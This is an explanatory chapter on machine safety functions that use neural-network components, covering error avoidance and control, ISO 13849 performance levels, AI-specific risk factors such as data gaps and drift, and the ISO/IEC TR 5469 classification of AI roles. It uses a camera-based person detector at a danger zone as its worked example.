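# Avoiding and controlling the errors of AI components in machine safety functions

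## Safety functions and the two ways of dealing with errors

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that keeps saws, presses, robots and other machinery from injuring the people near them. Much of this protection relies on control systems, in which a sensor detects a hand or body where it should not be, a controller evaluates the signal, and the machine stops. For decades engineers built such systems from switches, light beams and programs in which a person had written every rule. Some developers now add learned components, whose behaviour is derived from data by machine learning. A typical example is a neural network that detects people in camera images. Unlike a simple light beam, it can tell a person from a pallet, but it also makes errors that conventional safety engineering never had to deal with.

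Engineers have two ways of dealing with errors in a safety system, and both are older than machine learning. Error avoidance means keeping errors out of the system during specification, development and maintenance. Error control means detecting or tolerating errors during operation so that they do not lead to harm.

### What a safety function does

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. This definition comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, uses the same definition for systems that contain AI.

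The word "specific" matters in practice. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, gives the example of a guard door with five drives behind it. If the safety function is defined as "opening the door stops all five drives", its failure rate includes those of all five and may be too high. If only two of the drives can hurt somebody standing at the door, the designer does better to define the function for those two.

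A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the hazard cannot cause harm. For most machines this is standstill with the power off, so a blown fuse leads to the same harmless condition as a deliberate stop. But a raised load can drop when its drive loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) describes a harder case, a walking humanoid, which falls over when it loses power. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which depends on the robot's own control software continuing to work.

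Designers reduce a machine's risks in order of priority, first through safe design, then through guards and protective devices, and last through information for users. Safety functions, with or without a learned component, belong to the second step. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine in detail. The resting knife could cut a hand, so the designer links it mechanically to the clamping bar, which covers it. That hazard then needs no safety function. A moving knife too weak to injure would not cut paper, so the designer adds a two-hand control, which keeps the operator's hands on the buttons during the cut, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that interrupts the cut when another person reaches in. Warnings and instructions alone are acceptable only in the exceptional cases where no technical measure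 is economically reasonable.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the engineering definitions of fault, error and failure, words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday language. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the unit no longer does what it should.

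A machine might have a guard door with a position switch, a small safety controller, and two contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) in series between the motor and its supply. Damage to the controller's memory is a fault. If the controller then computes "door closed" while the door is open, that is an error. If the motor keeps turning as a result, the safety function has failed.

Failures are either random or systematic. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a physical part degrades or something disturbs it. The failure rate across many transistors, for example, is still fairly stable, so engineers can calculate with it. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design or in a process, and only changing that cause eliminates it. A wrong line of code is the standard example. It produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return, and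 replacing the hardware does not help. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, functional safety was mainly about random hardware failures as long as safety functions were pure hardware. Software shifted the emphasis to systematic failures.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Contactor contacts wear with every switching cycle, and engineers convert the rated number of cycles into a failure rate, as they would for a random failure. Yet Hauke and colleagues, in their 2019 guide, list wear and incorrect maintenance among the causes of systematic failure. Both treatments make sense. The failure rate should cover contacts that fail early, within their rated life. But if a contact fails because the maintenance plan left it in service for twice its rated life, somebody can find and remove the cause.

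### Performance levels

ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people unprotected.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in continuous running | Corresponding SIL |
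|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

These times look very long for a single machine but are easier to grasp for a fleet. A thousand machines running round the clock at the highest failure rate that level d allows would together have about nine dangerous failures a year. Not all of these would injure someone, because a person would also have to be in the danger zone before anyone noticed the failure.

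The last column refers to the safety integrity level (SIL), a parallel scale from IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart IEC 62061. A technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010) treats ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 as different methods that achieve comparable risk reduction when engineers apply them correctly. The SIL scale has one further level, SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than level e. *Concepts and Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives railway signalling as a typical use.

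The risk determines how good a safety function must be. The designer assesses whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they can still get out of the way. For the guillotine, the injury would be serious, people are exposed often, and they can hardly ever get out of the way, which leads to level e.

The level a safety function achieves depends on the whole chain from sensor to motor switch. The failure rates of parts connected in series add up, so a chain can end up a level below its weakest part. Besides achieving a low enough failure rate, the designer must take suitable measures against software errors and other systematic failures, which have no failure rate to include in the calculation. If the specification contains a mistake, the chain does not reach the required level, even if its components are excellent and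 the calculated failure rate is low enough.

### Avoidance and control on an ordinary device

The guard door example illustrates both measures. A contactor's contacts can wear until they weld together and no longer open. Avoiding this error means choosing a contactor rated for the number of switching cycles the machine will need and replacing it before it reaches that number. Controlling it means keeping the machine safe even if a contact welds. The second contactor still cuts the power, and auxiliary contacts mechanically linked to the main ones signal to the controller that the first has stuck. The controller then prevents the machine from restarting until someone repairs the fault.

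Now suppose that a programmer makes a mistake. The motor may run only if the door is closed and the production controller commands motion, but the programmer writes "or" instead of "and", so the motor can run with the door open. In the 2025 guide, Hauke and colleagues rule out this kind of "or" link for enabling dangerous movements, and they note that modern programming tools can block such mistakes automatically. This rule, the automatic block, a colleague's review of the code and a test with the door open are all forms of avoidance. For control, the designer could add a second controller with a program written separately by another team, and let the motor run only when both controllers allow it. A second copy of the same program would not help, because it would contain the same "or".

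The standard puts avoidance first, but the 2025 guide acknowledges that avoidance never succeeds completely, so control measures are there to handle the errors that remain. Some of these measures work against both kinds of failure. For example, a second channel that compensates for a worn contact may also catch a programming mistake, provided the two channels really differ.

### A hard case: the self-test at start-up

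Each time somebody switches the machine on, the controller might open each contactor in turn, check that it has really opened, and only then allow motion. This test is a form of control, even though it takes place before work begins, because the fault is already in the machine when the test finds it. The test doesn't remove the fault's cause; it only keeps the fault from hurting anybody. The overview in the 2019 guide by Hauke and colleagues likewise lists automatic tests, which the product runs by itself, under control, and function testing, which people carry out before the machine goes into service, under avoidance.

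Testing only at start-up can be rather weak control, though. A contact that welds ten minutes after start-up stays undetected until the next start. If people open the door once an hour and the machine starts once per eight-hour shift, about eight people rely on the door switch before the fault is detected. With two contactors, the second can still switch off the machine. For controls with a single channel and automatic tests, the 2015 edition of ISO 13849 therefore expected at least 100 tests for every use of the safety function, or a test at the moment of use. For this door, 100 tests per use would mean one test every 36 seconds.

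Some tests also help to avoid errors. Hydraulic valves can stick if they stay in one position for a long time, because fine dirt settles in the gap around the moving part. The 2025 guide by Hauke and colleagues recommends switching them regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours. A test that moves the valve shows whether it is stuck and also makes it less likely to stick later. The distinction between avoiding and controlling errors therefore applies better to effects than to devices, since one measure can have both effects.

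### What a learned component is made of

A conventional program consists of rules that somebody wrote, whereas a neural network consists of a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Nobody chose the multipliers, called weights, by hand. A network that recognises people in pictures commonly has millions of weights.

Training sets the network's weights. The developers collect pictures and mark where each one shows a person; the marked pictures are the training data. A training program feeds a picture through the network, compares the output with the mark, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this many times for all the pictures. In the simplest arrangement, the developers then freeze the weights, so the component does not learn while the machine is running.

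Nobody in this process writes down what a person looks like. The data take the place of that specification, so any gaps in the data carry over to the component. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that training can overemphasise common cases and overlook rare but critical ones. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British engineering institution IET, similarly states that the algorithm inherits the imperfections of its input data. Such AI-specific risk factors are properties of the technology that can cause dangerous errors even when every part is intact. They are the main reason conventional measures need additions.

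To find out how good the network is, the developers test it on a second collection of marked pictures, the test set, which they keep out of the training. A network can do very well on its training pictures by fitting their peculiarities, such as the yellow vests that everybody happened to wear on the day of the recording. The test set shows only how the network does on new pictures of the same sort, so if everybody in it wears a yellow vest too, the test won't reveal this weakness.

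The network usually outputs a number rather than a yes or no. This confidence score might run from 0 to 1, with higher values for pictures that more strongly resemble the training pictures with people in them. Only a check against data can show whether a score of 0.9 means that the network is right nine times out of ten. The developers set a decision threshold, and the machine stops when the score is at or above it.

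Lowering the threshold reduces missed workers but increases unnecessary stops. Suppose a crouching worker, half hidden behind a pallet, gets a score of 0.35, and a coat on a hook gets 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the machine keeps running in both cases. At 0.3, it stops for the worker but also for the coat. A threshold of 0.34 would separate these two, but across thousands of workers and coats the scores overlap, so no threshold classifies them all correctly.

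### A camera at the danger zone

In this example, a machine has a danger zone that people occasionally have to enter. A camera above the zone sends 20 frames per second to a neural network. When the network's score for the presence of a person reaches the threshold, a safety controller opens the contactors and the machine stops, which is its safe state. On average, one person enters the zone per hour. The safety function has to reach performance level d, which means at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real installation.

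Level d is a plausible requirement for such a machine. The injury would be serious and the machine moves too fast for anybody to dodge it, but exposure is infrequent. ISO 13849 counts exposure as frequent only if people enter the zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. One entry per hour, averaging no more than three minutes, is within both limits. With frequent exposure, the same machine would need level e.

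The detector can miss a person or stop the machine unnecessarily (a false stop). Missing a person in one frame may not matter much, because the next frame follows 50 milliseconds later, and somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only 7.5 centimetres in that time. A miss is dangerous if it lasts until the machine can no longer stop in time. False stops injure nobody directly, but they can leave people unprotected, because operators tend to bypass protective devices that get in the way of their work.

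The conventional part of the chain uses little of the permitted failure rate, which leaves most of it for the camera, the computer and the network. In a Siemens emergency-stop circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the safety controller with its input and output modules accounts for five dangerous failures per billion hours, half a percent of the upper limit for level d. Engineers devised this limit for parts that break, so counting the network's misses against it is an assumption. Under that assumption, at one entry per hour, the limit allows less than one dangerous miss per million entries.

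## How learned components go wrong without anything breaking

A detector can fail to detect a person even when its camera and computer work as built and its program has no coding errors. Replacing every part with an identical new one would not prevent the same miss. Such errors come from AI-specific risk factors, which conventional software lacks or has only to a minor degree.

### Two lists of risk factors

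Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, list eight factors collected from research literature, quality assurance methods and draft regulations. They checked whether the list would have led an assessor to the technical defects that investigators found after recent fatal accidents. Some of the accidents involved weak hardware, which was missing from the list, so they added it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards, has six groups of factors.

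| Factor | Steimers and Schneider | ISO/IEC | Bearing on the camera at the danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | ethical | not a separate factor | it may miss some groups of people more often |
| Privacy | ethical | not a separate factor | none on misses, but the pictures show employees |
| Automation and control | ethical | included | nobody may be standing by to stop the machine |
| Complex task and environment | reliability and robustness | included | vague specification, gaps in data, changed surroundings |
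| Transparency and explainability | reliability and robustness | included | developers cannot see why it missed somebody |
| Security against hostile inputs | reliability and robustness | included | somebody could manipulate what the camera sees |
| Hardware | reliability and robustness | included | a memory fault could alter a weight |
| Maturity of the technology | reliability and robustness | included | little experience exists of where it fails |

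The agreement on six factors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Steimers and Schneider checked their own list against the ISO/IEC working group's drafts, and long passages of the two texts match almost word for word.

The lists differ mainly over ethics. Steimers and Schneider count fairness as an ethical matter, but concede that fairness measures also make a system more robust. The two are hard to separate in a person detector, because a network that misses wheelchair users more often than other people is both unfair and dangerous. Steimers and Schneider also treat automation as an ethical question, whereas ISO/IEC treats it as directly affecting safety, since it determines whether anybody can step in after an error. ISO/IEC lists vague specifications alongside complex environments, while Steimers and Schneider regard the vagueness as a result of complexity, because nobody can fully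 specify a complex task.

Neither list separates the factors that produce errors from those that make errors harder to find or stop. Opacity, for example, gives developers less chance of noticing a network's weakness before somebody gets hurt, but it doesn't make the network miss more people.

### From cause to failure

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how a weakness in a trained network can lead to harm. A problem in development, such as missing training pictures, limits what the network learns. This limit, called an insufficiency, has no effect until a triggering input arrives, for example a picture of a worker in unusual clothing. The network then gives a wrong output, and the system fails if later processing steps do not compensate.

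This is close to the older sequence of fault, error and failure, with the insufficiency in place of the fault. The difference matters for testing because an inspection of the parts would find nothing wrong. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, use a similar sequence for automated driving. Their examples of errors include missed objects, detections of objects that aren't there, wrong positions, unreliable confidence scores and answers that take too long. They stress that not every error leads to a failure.

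How many errors the camera system can tolerate depends on its surroundings. Suppose people first come into view 90 centimetres from the moving parts, and the machine needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres during the stop. The detector can therefore miss them for the first 45 centimetres, or six frames.

Neighbouring frames show the same person in nearly the same pose and light, so whatever hides the person in one frame probably hides them in the next. This would make a run of misses more likely than if the frames were independent. With an independent 10% chance of a miss in each frame, seven misses in a row would happen once in ten million entries, well within the limit for performance level d. Burton likewise distinguishes scattered errors, which later processing can filter out, from consecutive ones, which are harder to detect.

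### Five ways to miss a person

Errors can start with a vague specification, such as "stop when a person is in the zone". In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector for cars, the developers have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the detector must still recognise, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Suppose nobody decides these things for a machine's danger zone, and some training pictures show only the legs of a fitter lying under a conveyor. Some annotators mark a person there and others do not. Training then raises the "person" score for one picture and lowers it for a similar one, and the network ends up giving a pair of legs a score of about 0.4. If the machine stops only when the score reaches 0.5, it keeps running with the fitter inside.

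Steimers and Schneider suggest rewording such requirements. Developers can allow a robot arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can describe completely, instead of forbidding it to reach for humans. Similarly, the camera could stop the machine unless the zone looks like one of a few known harmless scenes. This would work for a zone that is normally empty, but poorly for one where pallets of all shapes pass through.

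Gaps in the training data are another cause. Steimers and Schneider point out that a network that recognises people in photos from social networks may not recognise workers in protective equipment, because it has no data on them. A welder in a mask, hood and leather apron shares few visible features with the people in those photos, so the network might give the welder a score of 0.2. Adding a million more photos of the same kind would not help. Adding photos of welders might not be enough either, because, as ISO/IEC cautions, a network does not always learn perfectly what is in its data.

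Data that were adequate at first can also become inadequate when the surroundings change. In data drift, the inputs move away from those used in training. If the developers recorded all their pictures in summer, the low December sun may cast long shadows that hide a worker in dark clothes. A replacement camera that produces slightly brighter or darker pictures can have a similar effect. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. Suppose the network has learned to ignore people behind a yellow line, and the operator later increases the machine's speed. The machine now takes longer to stop, so somebody just behind the line is too close. The picture looks the same as before, so the frozen network still ignores that person.

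A slight change in the picture can also shift the output a lot. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, trace this to the strong nonlinearity of neural networks, which also allows them to fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs. A worker who scores 0.55 through a clean lens might score 0.45 through a faint smear that a person would hardly notice. Random noise usually does less damage than its size suggests, because its effects across the many pixels largely cancel out, but an attacker can calculate a disturbance whose effects add up.

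Stopping the machine whenever a score is near the threshold works as a precaution only if the wrong scores lie near the threshold. Steimers and Schneider explain that distance from the decision boundary indicates reliability only where training data are plentiful. Where there are few or none, the position of the boundary is unreliable. The welder might therefore score 0.01, as low as an empty floor, and lowering the threshold by any reasonable amount would not help.

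Checking the scores against data, as Burton suggests, does not rule this out. If 100 of 10,000 pictures with a score of 0.01 show a person, the score matches the actual frequency exactly, but all 100 may show welders.

### How serious the weaknesses are

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates five limitations of networks that interpret camera images in automated cars, using separate safety and security analyses. The five limitations come from Sämann and colleagues. The safety analysis considers how severe an injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still regain control. The security analysis considers how much damage an attacker could do and how easily they could do it.

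| Limitation | Example in a car | Risk level in the security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | high |
| Lack of robustness | a sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | high |
| Lack of explainability | hidden weaknesses escape validation | medium |
| Lack of plausibility | reports pedestrians floating in the air | medium |
| Lack of efficiency | recognises an obstacle too late to brake | medium or low |

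For safety, Pavlitska and colleagues also single out generalisation and robustness as critical and consider the impact of implausible outputs relatively low. They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on accident statistics.

The order seems plausible for the danger zone too, with some adjustments. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there can trigger a dangerous manoeuvre in a car, but at the danger zone it only stops the machine. Slow answers could matter more than the table suggests. With the distances assumed above, a network that needs 0.4 seconds per answer would exceed the allowance even if it never missed a person.

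### The same picture, missed every time

Suppose the frozen network always misses a worker in white overalls who crouches in front of a white control cabinet. This failure is systematic because the network will miss the worker every time it is given the same picture.

If one entry in 100,000 looks like this, then at one entry per hour the miss occurs on average about once in eleven years of continuous running, and nobody can predict when. That is a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the upper limit for level d. In the machine's logbook, it would look just like the failure rate of a part that wears out.

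A short formula shows where the randomness comes from. The probability p of a miss is a sum over all possible pictures i of people in the zone:

p = Σ P(i) × m(i)

Here P(i) is the probability that picture i arrives, and m(i) is 1 if the network misses the person in it and 0 otherwise. The values of m are fixed once the developers freeze the weights, so the only randomness is in which picture arrives. Burton defines acceptable safety in essentially this way, counting only inputs that meet the stated assumptions about the operating conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a network that recognises signs for a braking system. The network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier pictures, but the paper models its errors as random failures because it treats the inputs as random.

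Specialists disagree about whether to call such failures random or systematic. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes all machine-learning models as stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) write that the old rule that software fails only systematically is no longer tenable for most machine learning, but their example is a component that continues to learn in operation. Steimers and Schneider argue more convincingly that frozen networks are deterministic and only appear otherwise because their surroundings are complex.

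As with the mistaken "or" in the door program, a second copy of the network would not help, because it would miss the same worker, as would every other machine with that network. A contactor's failure rate also depends on use, but mainly on switching cycles, which the designer can count. The network's rate depends on what people wear, so it might rise a hundredfold overnight if the company started issuing white overalls to everybody, without any change to the machine.

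*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects hardware-style failure measurement for machine learning, partly because it does not reveal the design problems behind the failures. A failure rate is therefore not enough on its own, but this limitation does not justify dropping it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) takes a more useful approach. It treats the faults as systematic, accepts that some will probably remain, and estimates how likely they are to be activated in operation.

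### Why the conventional measures fall short

Functional safety has a well-tested set of measures against systematic failures in software. Burton notes that they suit errors such as a division by zero, but not the limits of what a network has learned. A perfectly programmed computer executes a badly trained network perfectly. Of the five problems that ISO/IEC lists with checking such networks, three form the premises of an argument (the other two are drift and outputs that seem unpredictable):

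1. **No prior specification.** Conventional developers write down each requirement, trace it to a piece of code and test that piece. With a network, the choice of training data replaces these individual statements. A reviewer may want to check the requirement "detect crouching people", but no identifiable group of weights corresponds to it.

2. **No separable behaviour.** Conventional developers assign measures to each risk and usually design them not to interfere with one another, so that they can check each separately. In a network, all the training pictures affect the same weights. If the developers add pictures of coats on hooks to reduce false stops, the score of a crouching worker may drop from 0.52 to 0.48, and the machine no longer stops for that worker.

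3. **Limited test coverage.** In a conventional program, the structure of the code roughly follows that of the problem. There may be one branch for an open door and another for a closed one, and testers can check that they have run both. A typical network has no such branches. A single picture can run practically all its code, so complete code coverage reveals next to nothing about other pictures. Nor can testers try all the inputs. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has a number of possible versions that runs to about 24,000 digits.

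If all three premises hold, a network can pass the conventional checks and still contain dangerous insufficiencies that nobody has noticed. The conventional measures may still be useful, but they are then not enough on their own.

The premises do not apply to every model that learns from data. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a die-casting plant where a decision tree, a learned model made of yes-or-no questions, detects faulty sensors and triggers a stop. Recognised software methods are sufficient for this tree because people can read it and it does not change in operation. The argument therefore depends on the model's size and opacity, and a large enough decision tree would have the same problems.

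### Is a frozen network just software?

A critic could object that a frozen network is deterministic software, so the methods for safe software should work on it too. Annex A of the ISO/IEC report seems to support this, because it reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, and marks most of them as applicable to AI.

ISO/IEC wrote the annex for elements that developers can already handle under existing standards, and considers deep networks unlikely to be among them. For several techniques that look inside the software, the annex also distinguishes between the libraries that execute a network and the network itself. Coding standards work for the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the network. Formal proof is possible for portions of the code, but hardly possible for a whole application. Testers can measure code coverage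 on the code that describes the network, but the results are less informative than for ordinary software, and covering the range of inputs remains difficult.

Some of the annex's verdicts are open to question. For example, it rules out stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, for AI elements, but the sign-recognising network described above is stateless.

The objection is stronger for techniques that treat the component as a closed box. Developers can test a network against a target probability, track its versions and repeat the tests after every change. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise finds its statistical methods largely applicable to any technology, provided that developers take extra care over problems such as over-fitting, as with the training pictures full of yellow vests.

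The premise about missing specifications also needs qualifying. The annex mentions standards for protective sensors that break person detection down into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels having to return a value within a stated tolerance. These requirements apply whatever software is used. Nolte and colleagues add that many of the difficulties blamed on AI come from operating in an open environment. A person detector written entirely by hand would also need a definition of "person", and its programmers would forget some cases too. Nolte and colleagues regard other difficulties as specific to AI, including the dependence on datasets, the opacity of the model and its sensitivity to small changes.

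So the objection holds for the code around the weights and for much of the testing from outside, but not for what the weights contain. One advantage of determinism is that developers can reproduce a known miss. Once they have the picture of the worker in white overalls, they can retrain the network and check that it now detects this worker. But retraining also changes how the network responds to other pictures, so they have to repeat the earlier tests, and even then they can't be certain how it will respond to pictures they have never tried.

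## What part a learned component may play in a safety function

The harm that an undiscovered weakness in a network can do depends on what the network is used for. If the network alone decides when the machine stops, failing to detect a person can lead to an injury, while the same error in a network that only counts people for a production report makes the count wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, therefore classifies AI components by their role and by how well developers can check them.

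### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level, from A1 to D, describes the learned component's role. It is unrelated to performance levels a to e, despite the similar letters.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety-related system; can make the function's decisions automatically | a network stops the machine when it detects a person |
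| A2 | part of the safety-related system; cannot make these decisions | a network checks a light curtain for signs of a fault |
| B1 | only a development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | a chatbot writes part of the stop program |
| B2 | only a development tool, for a function that cannot decide | a chatbot writes the display of fault messages |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | a network controls a gripper that sometimes jams, so that somebody has to enter the zone |
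| D | outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | a network inspects finished parts on its own computer |

The technology class describes how well developers can check the component. They can build and review a Class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. A Class II component also needs requirements and methods beyond those standards, which developers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

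One component can contain elements of different classes. The program libraries that execute a neural network can be Class I, while the deep network itself is more likely Class II or III. A learned model can also be Class I if it is simple enough. For example, a straight-line formula for a machine's stopping time at different speeds has only two learned numbers, and an engineer can check both against measurements and physics.

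| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | existing standards | existing standards plus "appropriate" additional requirements | no sufficient methods known |
| Level D | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the component may learn only during development. Only at level D may it go on learning in operation.

The scheme gives less guidance than the tables suggest. The entry for Class II is the same from A1 to C, so developers have to work out how much less a diagnostic network needs than one that stops the machine. The classes are also somewhat circular, because a deep network belongs to Class II if developers find sufficient methods and to Class III if they don't. They may not know which class applies until the end of the project.

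### Four cases

The camera that stops the machine is at level A1, and its network is Class II at best. If the developers cannot show that the network meets performance level d, it is Class III, and TR 5469 provides no way to use it in this role. The same network might qualify as Class II in a lesser role, because the definition of Class II refers to the *necessary* risk reduction, and an additional aid needs to reduce risk much less than the machine's only means of detecting people.

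A network that only diagnoses a conventional sensor is at level A2, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this assessment can change with the importance of the diagnosis. Suppose a sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and only the network can detect these failures. To keep the rate of undetected dangerous failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for performance level d, the network has to detect more than 90% of them in time. If it detects only 80%, the remaining rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which corresponds to level c. If the sensor already tests itself thoroughly and the network only gives early warning of dirt on the lens, a fault the network misses matters much less.

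The boundary with A1 is unclear too. The decision tree in the die-casting plant diagnoses sensors, but it also triggers a stop without human confirmation. That is arguably an automatic decision, which would make the tree A1.

AI used only in development is at level B1 or B2. If a chatbot writes the program that opens the contactors, the result is ordinary software, which people can read and test before relying on it. However, Beckers (2025) points out in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine protection, that many methods for checking software also examine how people developed it, and that the general standards call for qualified tools, a requirement a chatbot doesn't easily meet. Training the camera's network also happens during development, but it does not count as level B because the trained network then runs in the machine.

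A component that changes how often the safety function has to act is at level C. Suppose a conventional light curtain protects the danger zone, and a learned component controls a gripper inside it. After an update, the gripper drops more parts, and an operator has to go in every ten minutes instead of once an hour. Exposure is now frequent, so the light curtain's safety function has to reach level e instead of d. The existing safety function is therefore inadequate, even though the learned component is not part of it.

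### Acceptance criteria in three stages

For components that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 describes a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise (training is part of this stage), and processing inputs to generate outputs. The principle adds the data to what is assessed, whereas a conventional software process would hardly consider it.

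At each stage the developers name desirable properties, break these down into topics, choose methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the camera, the result might look like this, with illustrative criteria:

| Stage | Desirable property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | the pictures cover the people who enter the zone | count pictures by clothing, posture and light | at least 1,000 pictures of each listed combination |
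| Knowledge induction | the network detects people who were not in the training data | test it on pictures from other factories | no more misses than the specification permits |
| Processing and output | each answer arrives in time | measure response times under full load | every answer within 50 milliseconds |

The developers then have to argue that these criteria together satisfy a general principle of acceptable risk, for example that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This is the difficult part, because nothing in the three stages shows that 1,000 pictures are enough, or how having too few would affect the number of misses. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions an assurance case, another name for a safety case, as one way to present this argument, but does not include one for a machine like this.

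### Does the scheme fit control systems?

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) argues that TR 5469 conceives of AI too narrowly. In the text Ladkin quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to someone questioning it. According to the quoted text, the algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so existing methods can often ensure its integrity.

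Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, so that the pilot could steer normally even if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The network modifies the commands to the control surfaces and engines rather than answering questions about the aircraft, and a wrong command could cause an accident. The controller contains the AI itself and does not resemble a software library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

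The best reply to Ladkin is that the published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes. There, the *parameters* (in a neural network, the weights) hold the knowledge, and the model computes outputs from them and the inputs. Only the model without its parameters resembles a software library. A neural network in a flight controller fits the published definition well enough. Ladkin also treats prediction and command as irreconcilable, while acknowledging that prediction is only one example of an output. The published definition does not rule out commands as outputs.

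Part of the criticism still holds after this reply. The diagram of the three stages omits feedback loops, in which a component's output changes its next input, and flight control depends on such a loop. A controller that keeps learning in flight would also break the rule that components at levels A1 to C learn only during development. Neither problem matters much for the camera at the danger zone, because its weights are frozen and stopping the machine hardly changes the camera's image.

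This dispute could have practical consequences even though TR 5469 contains only guidance. Ladkin notes that courts and other outside organisations also use non-binding standards documents to judge what counts as good practice.

### Assistance functions

Since it is hard to prove that a learned component is good enough for a safety function, many developers offer it as an assistance function instead. German test bodies have drawn up a test principle for such systems, GS-BAU-70. Beckers cites the December 2022 edition, which defines an assistance system as one that supports the users of stationary or mobile machines in operating tasks, or counteracts errors and misconduct in these tasks. Formally, such a system contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, so manufacturers may use it only in addition to existing safety functions or devices. A newer edition is DGUV Test's *Principles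 for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (February 2026).

According to Beckers, a system with this label still has to be reliable, its function and reliability have to be transparent to operators, and it must not create new hazards. Developers also have to consider its foreseeable use. The principle has no technical requirements specific to AI, but Beckers recommends taking AI-specific errors into account.

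Whether the label still fits once operators rely on the system depends on what provides the required protection. For example, the driver of a wheel loader has to check the mirrors before reversing. If the driver checks but still overlooks a person behind the loader once in 1,000 times, and a camera added by the manufacturer misses one person in 20, both fail only once in 20,000 times, provided their misses are independent. But if the driver gets used to the warnings and checks the mirrors only one time in ten, the person goes unnoticed about 45 times in 1,000. That is 45 times as often as with a driver who always checks and has no camera. Skipping the mirrors one time in 50 already cancels the camera's benefit.

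The label no longer fits in this case, because the protection officially comes from the driver's attention but in practice comes from a camera that nobody has assessed as a safety function. Since this over-reliance is foreseeable, the developers ought to consider it under GS-BAU-70 itself. If a light curtain instead provides the required protection and the camera only gives an early warning, operators may still come to rely on the warning, but the light curtain stops the machine just as reliably as before. An assistance function is therefore much easier to justify when it supplements a technical safety function than when it supplements human attention.

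### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving behaviour"

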